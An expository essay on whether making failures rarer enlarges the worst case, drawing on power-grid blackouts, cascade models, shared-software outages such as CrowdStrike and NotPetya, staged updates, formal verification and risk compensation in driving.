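Utilities connect their grids to share spare power plants. For example, a region might have ten 100-megawatt plants, each out of service 5% of the time, and a constant demand of 800 megawatts. It runs short when three or more plants are out at once, which happens for about 100 hours a year. If it joins an identical region, the two run short only when at least five of the twenty plants are out, which happens for about 23 hours a year. But a single failure could now cut off as much as 1,600 megawatts, up from 800.

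Links between regions allow one that is short of power to import it from others. During a severe cold spell in January 2024, the northwestern United States and western Canada imported an average of 4,900 megawatts for five days, mostly surplus power from farther south, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces standards for the continent's main grids. Texas, which runs a separate grid with few links to its neighbors, could import much less power during the freeze of February 2021. Its operators had to cut power to millions of people, many of them for days, to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

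The historian Julie Cohn writes that blackouts have become larger and longer as interconnected systems have grown. The largest possible blackout has certainly grown, since in 1900 the failure of a town's own generator could cut power only to that town. The grid of western North America could now lose about 150,000 megawatts at once, according to *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016). The largest blackout there between 1984 and 2006 was 30,390 megawatts, about a fifth of that. Nobody knows whether a complete collapse is practically impossible or just too rare to have happened yet.

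### Forest fires and the OPA model

Connecting power grids directly increases the size of the worst possible blackout. Some researchers think that preventing small blackouts can also make large ones more frequent. Carreras, Lynch, Newman and colleagues explored this idea in *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems* (2003) and illustrated it with a model of forest fires.

In the model, trees grow at random on empty plots, lightning occasionally strikes a tree, and the fire spreads to neighboring trees. Burned patches act as firebreaks. If firefighters put out the small fires, these gaps fill in, and a fire that escapes has more connected forest to burn. The change can be abrupt. On a large square grid where fire spreads to the four nearest plots, unbroken forest stretches from one side to the other once trees fill about 59% of the plots. A lightning strike burns only a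 patch when trees fill 55% of the plots, but it can burn most of the forest at 65%.

For power grids, the researchers used a simulation called OPA, after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. It works as follows:

1. Average demand grows slowly over the years and varies at random from day to day.
2. Each day the program chooses how much each power plant should produce to meet demand without exceeding the limits of the lines. If it can't meet all the demand, it cuts off some customers.
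3. A line may fail by chance, and overloaded lines may fail too. After each failure the program recalculates the flows, which may overload more lines, until the failures stop.
4. After a blackout, engineers upgrade the lines that failed. They also add power plants as demand grows.

Growing demand pushes the lines toward their limits, and upgrades pull them back. The simulated grid settles where these effects balance, with many small blackouts and a few very large ones. Physicists call this *self-organized criticality* because the system reaches the brink of large failures without anyone directing it there.

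The researchers then gave the operators the ability to prevent failures when only a few lines were overloaded. At one setting, blackouts with 1 to 10 line failures fell by 40%, while those with none or more than 10 rose by 110%. The total fell by 15%. These percentages imply the following numbers for every 100 blackouts before the change:

| Line failures in the blackout | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
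| 1 to 10 | 83 | 50 |
| None, or more than 10 | 17 | 35 |
| All blackouts | 100 | 85 |

A utility that counted blackouts would report an improvement. But total harm would rise if the average blackout in the second row did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as the average one in the first. The 110% figure doesn't show how much the largest blackouts increased, because the second row also includes blackouts without any line failures, in which the grid can't deliver enough power, and these may be small.

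Under a stronger version of the same policy, results improved immediately but worsened over the following years. Fewer lines failed, so engineers upgraded fewer of them, and as demand grew the lines ran closer to their limits. Anyone who evaluated the policy after a short trial would have approved it. The paper's statements about settings above 20 are not fully consistent, so the policy's effect when operators can handle that many overloads is unclear.

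In this simulation, preventing small blackouts made large ones more likely by using up the spare capacity that would have contained them. It didn't make the largest possible blackout any bigger, since the whole grid could always have gone dark. The result depends on the assumption that engineers mainly strengthen lines that have failed. Real planners forecast demand and test whether the grid could survive the loss of any one line, so they can add capacity before a line fails. If they do this well, preventing small blackouts doesn't have to reduce spare capacity.

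There is slight evidence that past blackouts influence later ones, as the model predicts. Carreras and colleagues measured this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when events have no long-term memory and higher when periods of large blackouts tend to persist. The exponent was about 0.6 for the eastern grid. For the western grid it was 0.46 or 0.53, depending on how they measured size, which suggests little or no memory.

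In *Does size matter?* (2014), Carreras, Newman and Dobson applied the same approach to the question of how large a grid should be. They compared the benefits of size with the risk of larger failures in a simulated grid, and found what seemed to be an optimal size. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht found an optimal number of links between two networks. A few links reduced large cascades because each network could pass some of its excess load to the other. Too many links made it easier for cascades to cross between the networks, and also let the combined system hold more load that could feed a cascade. Their model moves load between neighbors like grains in a sandpile, which is much simpler than real power flow, so a utility can't use it to decide how many lines to build.

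The type of link also matters. Direct-current links let grids trade power without running in step, so they pass on far fewer disturbances. Québec, which connects to its neighbors mainly through these links, escaped most of the 2003 blackout, and southern India escaped most of the 2012 Indian blackout.

### City sizes as a rival explanation

The OPA model produces a heavy tail like the one in real blackout records, but other processes could produce it too. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) propose that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. When lines fail, a grid can break into separate islands, some of which have too few power plants for their population. The number of people who lose power then depends mostly on the size of the largest city in the island. American city sizes have a tail exponent of about 1.37,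 and the researchers found a similar exponent for the number of customers affected by American blackouts.

According to this theory, upgrading the grid makes big blackouts somewhat rarer but doesn't change the tail exponent. The researchers therefore doubt that upgrades are the best defense and suggest local generation and storage, which would help people get through a blackout of a given length. The theory does not imply that preventing small failures makes large ones more common.

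The theory's support is also incomplete. In a simulation of the German grid, 90% to 98% of blackouts involved only one separation, depending on how heavily the lines were loaded, which fits the theory better than a long chain of small losses would. But the simulated blackouts did not have a heavy tail. Nesti and colleagues attribute this to the network's size, since it had fewer than 600 nodes and about 10,000 might be necessary. The match with city sizes also depends on the data. Carreras and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.82 to 0.92 for the number of customers who lost power, well below 1.37.

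Weron and Simonsen raised a different objection to self-organized criticality, arguing that the times between blackouts did not fit the pattern it should produce. Carreras and colleagues replied that those times reflect what triggers blackouts, such as storms, rather than how the grid responds. Random triggers whose frequency changes slowly fit the data well. This answers the objection, but it doesn't show that self-organized criticality is the right explanation.

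### Large blackouts from 1984 to 2006

In *Large Blackouts in North America*, the longest detailed study of American blackouts, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) examined NERC's records from 1984 to 2006, concentrating on events that cut off at least 300 megawatts or 50,000 customers. Large blackouts did not become rarer, despite better computers, sensors and controls. Events of at least 300 megawatts happened about 12 times a year.

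Blackouts affecting more than 50,000 customers seemed to become more frequent, from a median of 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 afterward. Much of the increase was in the smaller of these blackouts, which utilities may simply have reported more often. After allowing for this, Hines and colleagues could reject the idea that large blackouts had become rarer, but could not conclude that they had become more common.

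It was unclear whether the largest blackouts were growing. The 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario affected about 30 million people, equivalent to 15% of the American population, and the 2003 blackout affected the equivalent of 17%, but two events can't establish a trend.

Average blackout sizes are no more helpful. In the western grid, the mean blackout above 100 megawatts was about 1,500 megawatts. Carreras and colleagues estimated that a one-year average would fall within 500 megawatts of that figure only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only about half the time. The average could therefore double or halve from one decade to the next without any change in the underlying risk.

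This record can't be used to test the OPA prediction that small blackouts become rarer while large ones become more common, because reporting of small events was mostly optional and Hines and colleagues had to leave them out. The series also has no good continuation. Texas A&M University (2025) tells its engineering students that the data are now dated, partly because the information available to researchers has changed.

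Standard reliability figures mostly reflect local outages. The average American customer lost power about 1.2 or 1.3 times a year in the 2000s, mainly because of local problems such as a branch falling on a neighborhood line. The events in NERC's records accounted for about 4% of those interruptions, so doubling their frequency would have raised the average by only about 4%. Many utilities also exclude the largest events from their figures.

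Large blackouts probably do more total harm than medium ones. Carreras and colleagues compared western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts with those between 100 and 1,000. Assuming that larger blackouts last longer, so that cost rises with the 1.5 power of size, they found that the large ones carried about 12 times the total risk of the medium ones. If cost is proportional to size, the ratio is less than 3. These estimates depend heavily on whether the record includes a blackout of the entire western grid, which has never happened. Adding one raises the ratios to about 55 and 5.

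If a blackout's cost grows as the 1.5 power of its size, the tail exponent for western blackouts falls from about 0.98 for size to about 0.65 for cost. In the earlier example of an industry that halves its accidents while its largest possible loss grows tenfold, the expected loss would rise by about 14% with an exponent of 0.65 but fall with one of 0.98. Whether connecting more grids is worthwhile may therefore depend on how much worse a long, wide blackout is than several short, local ones.

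Hines and colleagues also estimated that North America should expect a blackout of 186,000 megawatts about once in 100 years. That is three times the size of the 2003 blackout and more than the entire western grid could lose. The estimate is only a rough guide because it extends an uncapped Pareto distribution far beyond the observed events.

### NERC's trends since 2020

After the 2003 blackout, the United States made reliability standards mandatory. According to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008), utilities must now keep trees away from lines, train their operators and run the grid so it can survive any single failure. Fines can reach $1 million a day. Five years after the blackout, there was no evidence that the standards had made blackouts rarer.

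More recent figures are mixed. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages are becoming shorter and less severe, but the full assessment only partly supports this. NERC scores each day by the combined loss of power plants, transmission lines and customer supply. Between 2020 and 2024, the yearly total fell by 8% for transmission and 29% for lost supply, but rose by 12% for power plants. The overall score rose by 3%.

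The worst days show no steady trend. The highest daily score was about 4 in 2020, 26 during the Texas freeze of 2021, 11 during a winter storm in 2022, and between 4 and 5 in 2023 and 2024. Starting the comparison in 2021 instead of 2020 would therefore show a large improvement instead of none.

Some of NERC's figures resemble the pattern of fewer but larger events. Tornadoes, winter storms and thunderstorms caused fewer large transmission events in 2020–2024 than in 2019–2023, but the average event was slightly larger. The two periods share four of their five years, so the difference comes only from replacing 2019 with 2024. Hurricane Helene, in September 2024, caused 431 transmission outages, the most in any event since NERC's analysis began with 2015, but crews resolved 95% of them within eight days. The hurricane directly damaged lines across ten states, so the number of outages is weak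 evidence about cascades.

In March 2026, NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told Congress that many measures of grid operation were strong but that the risk of serious, long-lasting blackouts, some with national consequences, was rising (Robb, 2026, *Winter Storm Fern Lessons*). He called that January's Winter Storm Fern a near miss. About a million people lost power, mainly because ice brought down trees and local lines, but operators never had to cut off customers to save the main grid. They relied on 26 energy emergency alerts and 20 federal emergency orders. The storm was also milder than forecast, and closed schools and businesses reduced demand.

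In its next annual assessment, summarized by the American Public Power Association (2026), NERC warned that the margin for error was shrinking. Conventional power plants were unexpectedly out of service 9.2% of the time in 2025, compared with the usual 7% to 8%. Twice that year, data centers suddenly cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts, which can disturb a grid much as losing a power plant does.

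These warnings describe a grid that performs well from day to day while its reserves shrink, as in the OPA simulation. But Robb blames fast-growing demand, retiring power plants and slow construction, not success in preventing small failures. His warnings are also forecasts. Fern is probably evidence both that the margin is thin and that preparations after earlier storms worked.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

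At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first on the European grid caused by a cascade of excessive voltage, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

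The lines were not overloaded. A long high-voltage line that carries little power tends to raise the voltage around it. Power plants and devices called shunt reactors can counteract this by absorbing *reactive power*, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing any work. That day, several of these protections were missing or too slow, as ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) sets out:

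- Many solar and wind plants ran at a fixed setting and did not respond to changes in voltage.
- Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.
- Operators had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

Earlier that day, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators stopped the swings with standard measures that reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage. They also disconnected shunt reactors when the swings made the voltage too low, and did not reconnect all of them in time.

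The cascade began at 12:32:57, when plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected. Within 20 seconds, plants producing another 1,655 megawatts had disconnected too. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Automatic systems then cut off customers, which is the usual response to a shortage of power. This could not stop a cascade caused by excessive voltage, because cutting demand leaves lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The first 2,010 megawatts were about 6% of the 31,538 that the two countries lost, by the figures in Digital Substation (2026).

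The Iberian blackout is a poor match for the OPA simulation, in which preventing small failures leads to heavily loaded lines over many years. In the blackout, the lines were lightly loaded, and the measures operators took against the swings raised the voltage within minutes. Those measures were only one of many causes, and they left the voltage within the permitted range. The clearest similarity is the thin margin, since Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before plants began to disconnect. Plants with similar protection settings can also trip together, much as computers with the same faulty software can fail together.

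Interconnection both spread the damage and limited it. The failure began in southern Spain, and no plants in Portugal disconnected until about 12:33:18, but Portugal also lost all its power. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. A small area of southwestern France lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. France and Morocco then sent power across the same borders to help restart the Spanish grid. Portugal regained power after about 12 hours and Spain after 16.

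## Computing: shared software and simultaneous failure

The Spanish power plants that disconnected in April 2025 were partly reacting to one another. Computers can fail together without interacting, because millions of them run the same code. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which many systems stop at once because they share a component, design or supplier.

A firm that runs its own mail server may depend on one machine and one employee who knows how to fix it. A cloud provider, which runs such services for thousands of firms, keeps copies of the data in several places and has specialists on duty all night. When one customer finds a fault, the provider can fix it for everyone. This makes small failures rarer, but spare machines are little help against a fault in software that they all run.

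### One thousand firms, one supplier

Suppose 1,000 firms each run their own system, and each system fails independently on 1% of days. The firms then move to a shared service that fails on 0.1% of days.

| | Separate systems | Shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm is down on a given day | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected firm-days lost per year | 3,650 | 365 |
| Chance that all 1,000 firms are down on a given day | 1 in 10^2000 | 1 in 1,000 |

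Moving to the shared service prevents 90% of the lost firm-days, and the service has no outage in about seven years out of ten. But every firm is now down on the same day about once every 2.7 years. With separate systems, even 30 firms would be down on the same day only about once every 13,000 years.

The shared service does less total harm unless a firm-day lost in a general outage does more than ten times as much harm as one lost alone. A general outage could do more harm per firm-day if hospitals can't divert patients to their neighbors, or if every firm needs a repair technician on the same morning. It could also harm a firm less, since its customers can't switch to a rival that is down too. A tenfold difference seems unlikely for email but possible for payments or ambulance dispatch.

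Separate systems are rarely independent. If all 1,000 firms run the same version of Windows, one bad update can stop them all, so the shared service adds less danger than the last row of the table suggests.

### How often ordinary computing fails

Some of the best figures on failure rates are for hardware. Backblaze, a storage company that publishes data on its own hard drives, reported that 6.4% failed in 2014, 2.0% in 2016 and 1.6% in 2024. The denominator is sound because the company counts every day that each drive runs. However, one unreliable model pushed up the 2014 figure, and the rate has not improved steadily since 2016.

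Data center outages also seem to have become rarer. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, a research firm, 78% of operators in 2020 reported an outage in the previous three years, compared with 53% in 2024. The outages that remain may be more expensive. In 2019, 39% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. The share was 57% in the 2026 survey, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Inflation explains some of that increase. The surveys also count operators rather than hours of use, so a firm with fifty sites counts the same as a firm with one.

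Cloud services lack a good denominator for calculating failure rates. IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud SaaS Reliability Report* counts 30,246 outages in six months, but it counts a fault at one of Cloudflare's hundreds of locations the same as a global failure. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, commits to publishing summaries only of events with broad and significant effects, so its list omits small ones. Firms that ran their own servers seldom published their outages, so it is hard to compare their failure rates before and after they moved to the cloud. It is plausible that shared services fail less often, but this belief rests more on engineering arguments than on outage counts.

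### NotPetya, 2017

In 2017 hackers broke into the update servers of M.E.Doc, a tax program that most Ukrainian businesses used. On June 27 they used the servers to release NotPetya, malicious software that scrambled a computer's files and displayed a ransom demand, although paying could not restore the files. The American and British governments later identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence.

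Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed in March. Many firms had not installed the fix, and the stolen passwords let NotPetya reach even the machines that were patched. The attack therefore combined a shared supplier with a cascade, and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices.

The NotPetya malware forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, at a cost of up to $300 million. It also wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a local power cut had taken it offline. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

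### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behavior to detect. Because of the file, the software tried to read a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. It read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows, and the crash recurred each time the machine restarted.

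CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta alone canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

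The number of machines affected understates the harm because the organizations with the most to lose are also the most likely to pay for good security software. A product that protects them from many separate attacks can therefore also cause unusually important computers to fail at the same time.

### Microsoft 365, 2026

The largest cloud outage of 2025 or 2026 was probably Microsoft's in November 2026. That July, the company had begun installing a fix on the gateway servers that connect users to its email and office services. The fix contained a defect that could make servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's tests did not reproduce real operating conditions, and the company did not notice the defect for more than three months, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026).

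On November 12, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was unavailable. Microsoft had moved traffic from Teams, its meeting and chat service, onto the same gateway, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) concludes that these conditions would have been harmless without the defect. As servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers around the world, and many of those froze too. Rerouting normally keeps customers from noticing the loss of a server, but here it spread the failure, much as power from a failed line can overload neighboring lines.

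Most users could not reach their mailboxes for much of the next 24 hours. Within an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). The outage disrupted governments, courts, health services and banks.

Estimates of the insured loss range from less than $100 million to $700 million (Howard 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). The total loss was presumably larger, since many policies exclude the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage or don't cover a supplier's technical failures.

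The outage also shows that a supplier's reach can be measured before the supplier fails. Cyberwrite, which sells risk analysis to insurers, scanned 50,000 companies and found that 50.1% used Microsoft's Exchange Online for email. The share ranged from 31% in Spain to 71% in Australia. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that if every one of those customers had lost a full day's income, the loss would have been $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion. Firms with at least $1 billion in revenue made up 4% of these customers but would have accounted for more than 70% of that loss. Cyberwrite intended the estimate as a ceiling, and most companies kept trading without email.

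An AWS outage in October 2025 may have caused a larger insured loss than Microsoft's outage. AWS traced it to a hidden defect in the automated system that manages internet addresses for one of its databases. Other services could no longer find the database, and the disruption lasted more than 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). CyberCube, a risk modeling firm, estimated insured losses of up to $581 million for the AWS outage and up to $350 million for Microsoft's.

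### The Binance theft, 2026

A cryptocurrency exchange keeps its customers' assets together. This protects people who might lose their own passwords, but it puts far more money within reach of one thief. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

How much AI mattered is in dispute. Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, and the theft came during a rise in attacks carried out with AI agents. But the tool belonged to Binance, and the security executive Ori Segal argued that it was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

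Segal is probably right that the theft is weak evidence of what attackers can do with AI. North Korean hackers had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025 by tampering with a supplier's software. But Binance's use of AI was still essential to the loss if the thieves could not have reached the money without the tool, even if they used no AI themselves.

The Binance theft was about four times the size of the Bybit theft, the previous record. With a tail exponent of 0.55, the largest event would be at least four times the size of the second largest about 45% of the time, so the jump alone doesn't show that anything changed. Binance could also have lost far more, since it reported holding well over $100 billion of customers' assets in 2025.

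### Are the largest events growing?

The record for total damage has not clearly risen. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, about $13 billion in 2026 dollars, which is more than the usual estimates for any later computer failure or attack. Estimates for the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 also reach about $10 billion, though such early figures relied on guesses about lost working time. The $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike failure covers only large American companies, so the worldwide total could be close to NotPetya's.

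Losses at individual companies give more support to the idea that worst-case harm is growing. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 estimated that extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, while most reported direct losses were around half a million dollars. But many companies don't report their losses, and estimates of extreme losses depend on a few large cases. The studies of data breaches by Wheatley and colleagues, which found a heavier tail for hacks, have the same weaknesses.

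Surveys of average costs are less useful for tracking worst-case harm. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, found that downtime costs at the world's 2,000 largest companies had risen 50% in two years, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). That increase could come from more outages of the same size, or from more expensive small ones, even if the largest outages were no worse.

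Insurers also model disasters that have not happened. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, has published several such scenarios.

| Year | Scenario | Modeled economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Attack on cloud providers | $4.6 billion to $53 billion on average, depending on severity |
| 2018 | Leading cloud provider offline for 3 to 6 days, United States only | $7 billion to $15 billion |
| 2019 | Ransomware that spreads worldwide by email | $85 billion to $193 billion |
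| 2023 | Attack on a major payments system | $3.5 trillion over five years |

The increase in losses from 2018 to 2023 doesn't show that worst-case harm grew, because each scenario describes a different event. The 2023 figure also counts lost output across the world economy for years afterward. To measure growth, Lloyd's would have to rerun one scenario with the same method and newer data on who depends on whom.

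A simpler measure is the number of users that one failure could affect. Microsoft reported 258 million paid business subscriptions to its office services in early 2020 and more than 450 million in January 2026. The maximum number of users that a complete failure could cut off therefore grew by about 75% in six years, whether or not such a failure became more likely. This is good evidence that one supplier's capacity for harm grew, but it doesn't show how much harm each lost subscription would do.

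### Staged updates

A supplier can limit a common-mode failure by sending each update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent files like this one to everyone at once. It began releasing them in stages after the outage.

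Staging works only if the fault appears during the trial. Microsoft's defect stayed hidden for months, until the load was high enough. Google had a similar failure on June 12, 2025. It had installed new code region by region, but the faulty part did not run until someone added a policy with blank fields. According to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025), Google's systems copied that policy worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere. Companies therefore need to stage changes to data and settings as well as to code.

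Delaying a security update is also risky because it gives attackers more time. NotPetya exploited a flaw more than three months after Microsoft had released the fix. A few hours of testing would have stopped the faulty CrowdStrike file and added little to that risk, so releasing most updates in short stages looks worthwhile.

### Separate suppliers

In the example of 1,000 firms, replacing the single shared service with ten equally reliable ones, each serving 100 firms, would still lose 365 firm-days a year. There would be about ten times as many outages, each a tenth as large, and if the services failed independently, the chance of all ten failing on the same day would be negligible. But if the smaller suppliers were less reliable and failed on 0.2% of days, the firms would lose twice as much time. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, a firm that needed all ten services would be down on about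 1% of days, as often as when it ran its own system.

Suppliers that look separate may share a dependency. Cyberwrite examined 2,867 companies that routed their email through the security firms Proofpoint or Mimecast, and confirmed that 56% of them still used Exchange Online behind those services. Backup systems can also create new connections. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes how, on November 13, 2026, a link between Workday's disaster recovery system and its live databases caused an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies.

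Having two separate gateway systems helped during Microsoft's outage. Teams and Microsoft's file-sharing services could move to the system that still worked, but Exchange Online was too large to move in the same way.

### Formal verification

Testing checks a program on some inputs. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that the program has a certain property on every input the proof covers, including rare ones that a staged update would miss. Until recently, this took so much expert work that few programs had such proofs. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years.

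AI is making this much less work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. The proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

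A proof of this kind could have prevented the CrowdStrike failure, which was a memory error. It might also have eliminated the Windows flaw that NotPetya used, but it would not have stopped the attack from using stolen passwords or the hijacked update server. Microsoft's defect caused trouble under heavy load and was worse on servers with more processor cores, so a proof about single-threaded programs would probably have missed it. Proofs about code also cannot prevent deception such as a fake job interview.

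Libraries are a good place to start proving software correct, because a flaw in a library that thousands of programs use can spread to all of them, and a correction reaches them the same way. But a proof covers only the property that engineers specify. If they forget to require that a server keep responding under load, every program built on it can have the same weakness even though the proof is correct.

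## Does safer routine use make the worst case worse?

The five industries differ in how much of the pattern they show and in how well anyone has measured it.

| Industry | Routine accident rate | Worst-case capacity | Observed maximum | Did large events become more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Fell by about two thirds from 2005 to 2025 | Grew until the 1970s and slightly in 2007; now shrinking | 583 deaths (Tenerife, 1977) | No, they became rarer per flight |
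| Chemicals | Fell at American plants after about 2013; otherwise unknown | Probably grew before 1984; fell in the United States from 2000 to 2012 | 3,787 to more than 22,000 deaths (Bhopal, 1984) | Unknown |
| Nuclear power | Fell until about 1986, then roughly level | Grew until the 1980s, little since | Hundreds of billions of dollars (Chernobyl or Fukushima) | Probably not per reactor-year |
| Power grids | Unknown | Grew as grids joined | A region of about 600 million people (India, 2012) | Unknown; no decline in North America from 1984 to 2006 |
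| Computing | Probably fell, but poorly measured | Grew | About $10 billion (NotPetya, 2017) | Unknown |

The worst events are all accidents except NotPetya, which was an attack. Computing is the only industry where accident rates seem to be falling and worst-case harm rising today, and its accident rate is among the least certain figures.

In aviation, severe accidents have recently declined faster than minor ones, contrary to the pattern. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) gives a total accident rate of 1.27 per million flights over the last five years, almost the same as the 1.31 over the last ten. But fatal accidents per flight fell by almost 40% between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025.

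### Growth in scale and skill

Safer use and a larger worst case may both result from an industry's growth. As sales rise, companies build larger units because these cost less per ton or per seat. The industry also gains experienced engineers, better materials and stricter regulators, which make accidents rarer. If growth explains both trends, companies would have built larger units even without the safety work, and would have had more accidents.

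The history of reactor sizes fits this explanation. Utilities that ordered large reactors in the 1960s had almost no safety record to trust, although engineers' calculations may have reassured them.

Severe accidents can also lead to safer routine use. Wheatley and colleagues list several examples from nuclear power. After an experimental reactor in Idaho went out of control in the 1950s, designers had to ensure that a rise in a reactor's power would tend to slow the reaction. A 1957 accident at Windscale in England led to the principle of having several barriers against a radioactive release, and Three Mile Island led to full-scale control room simulators.

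### Risk compensation

People who feel safer may take more risks, which researchers call *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to seat belts and other required safety features by driving more aggressively, and that this canceled the benefit. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, says that later work proved his results wrong.

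*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) tests the idea on features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings. It links all vehicles registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to police accident reports. Carmakers added the features to different versions of the same model in different years, so the economists could compare very similar cars with and without them. For example, the top version of the Acura MDX got the features in model year 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version did not get them in that period.

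The features reduced a driver's risk of any accident by 11% to 14%, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These figures include the effect of any change in how people drove. They would be too high if careful drivers had chosen the more expensive versions for their safety features, but household data gave no sign of this. Two of the three economists had helped write a 2006 study which found that riskier driving seemed to offset the initial benefit of airbags, so they were not inclined to dismiss such an effect.

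IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) also reports that crashes fell further as Mazda combined more of these features in its cars.

The evidence is less reassuring for partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT had ten volunteers drive a Volvo with this kind of system for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

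In another study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. Between the first week and the fourth, attention reminders per mile rose by 26%, but the more serious warnings that follow an ignored reminder fell by 64%. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) explains that drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time and then return to what they were doing.

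These studies used small samples and measured attention rather than crashes. But the NTSB concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on Ford's hands-free system contributed to two fatal crashes (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of technology is that emergency braking leaves the driver's task unchanged, while partial automation replaces driving with watching, which people do badly when little goes wrong.

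Outside cars, risk compensation often appears but seldom cancels the whole benefit. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) compared American behavior before and after mask orders. People subject to the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home and went to restaurants more, but it was unclear whether this raised or lowered transmission. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports compensation that was "at best partial". In a systematic review of 23 studies on bicycle helmets, 18 did not support the idea that wearers take more risks. Only two clearly supported it, and both came from the same laboratory.

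### The levee effect

Most of these studies concern how often accidents happen. An inattentive driver is more likely to crash, but the car can do no more damage than before. Trust makes the worst case worse only if it leads people to put more within reach of a single event.

A levee can make the worst flood more damaging by encouraging people to build behind it, as the geographer Gilbert White described in 1945. Suppose a river floods 1,000 homes once every ten years on average, and a new levee holds back every flood except one that comes about once a century. Expected losses fall from 100 flooded homes a year to 10. If people feel safe and build another 2,000 homes there, expected losses rise to 30 a year, still 70% below the original level, but the worst flood now reaches 3,000 homes instead of 1,000. Expected losses would exceed their old level only if the number of homes grew more than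 tenfold or each flooded home suffered much more damage.

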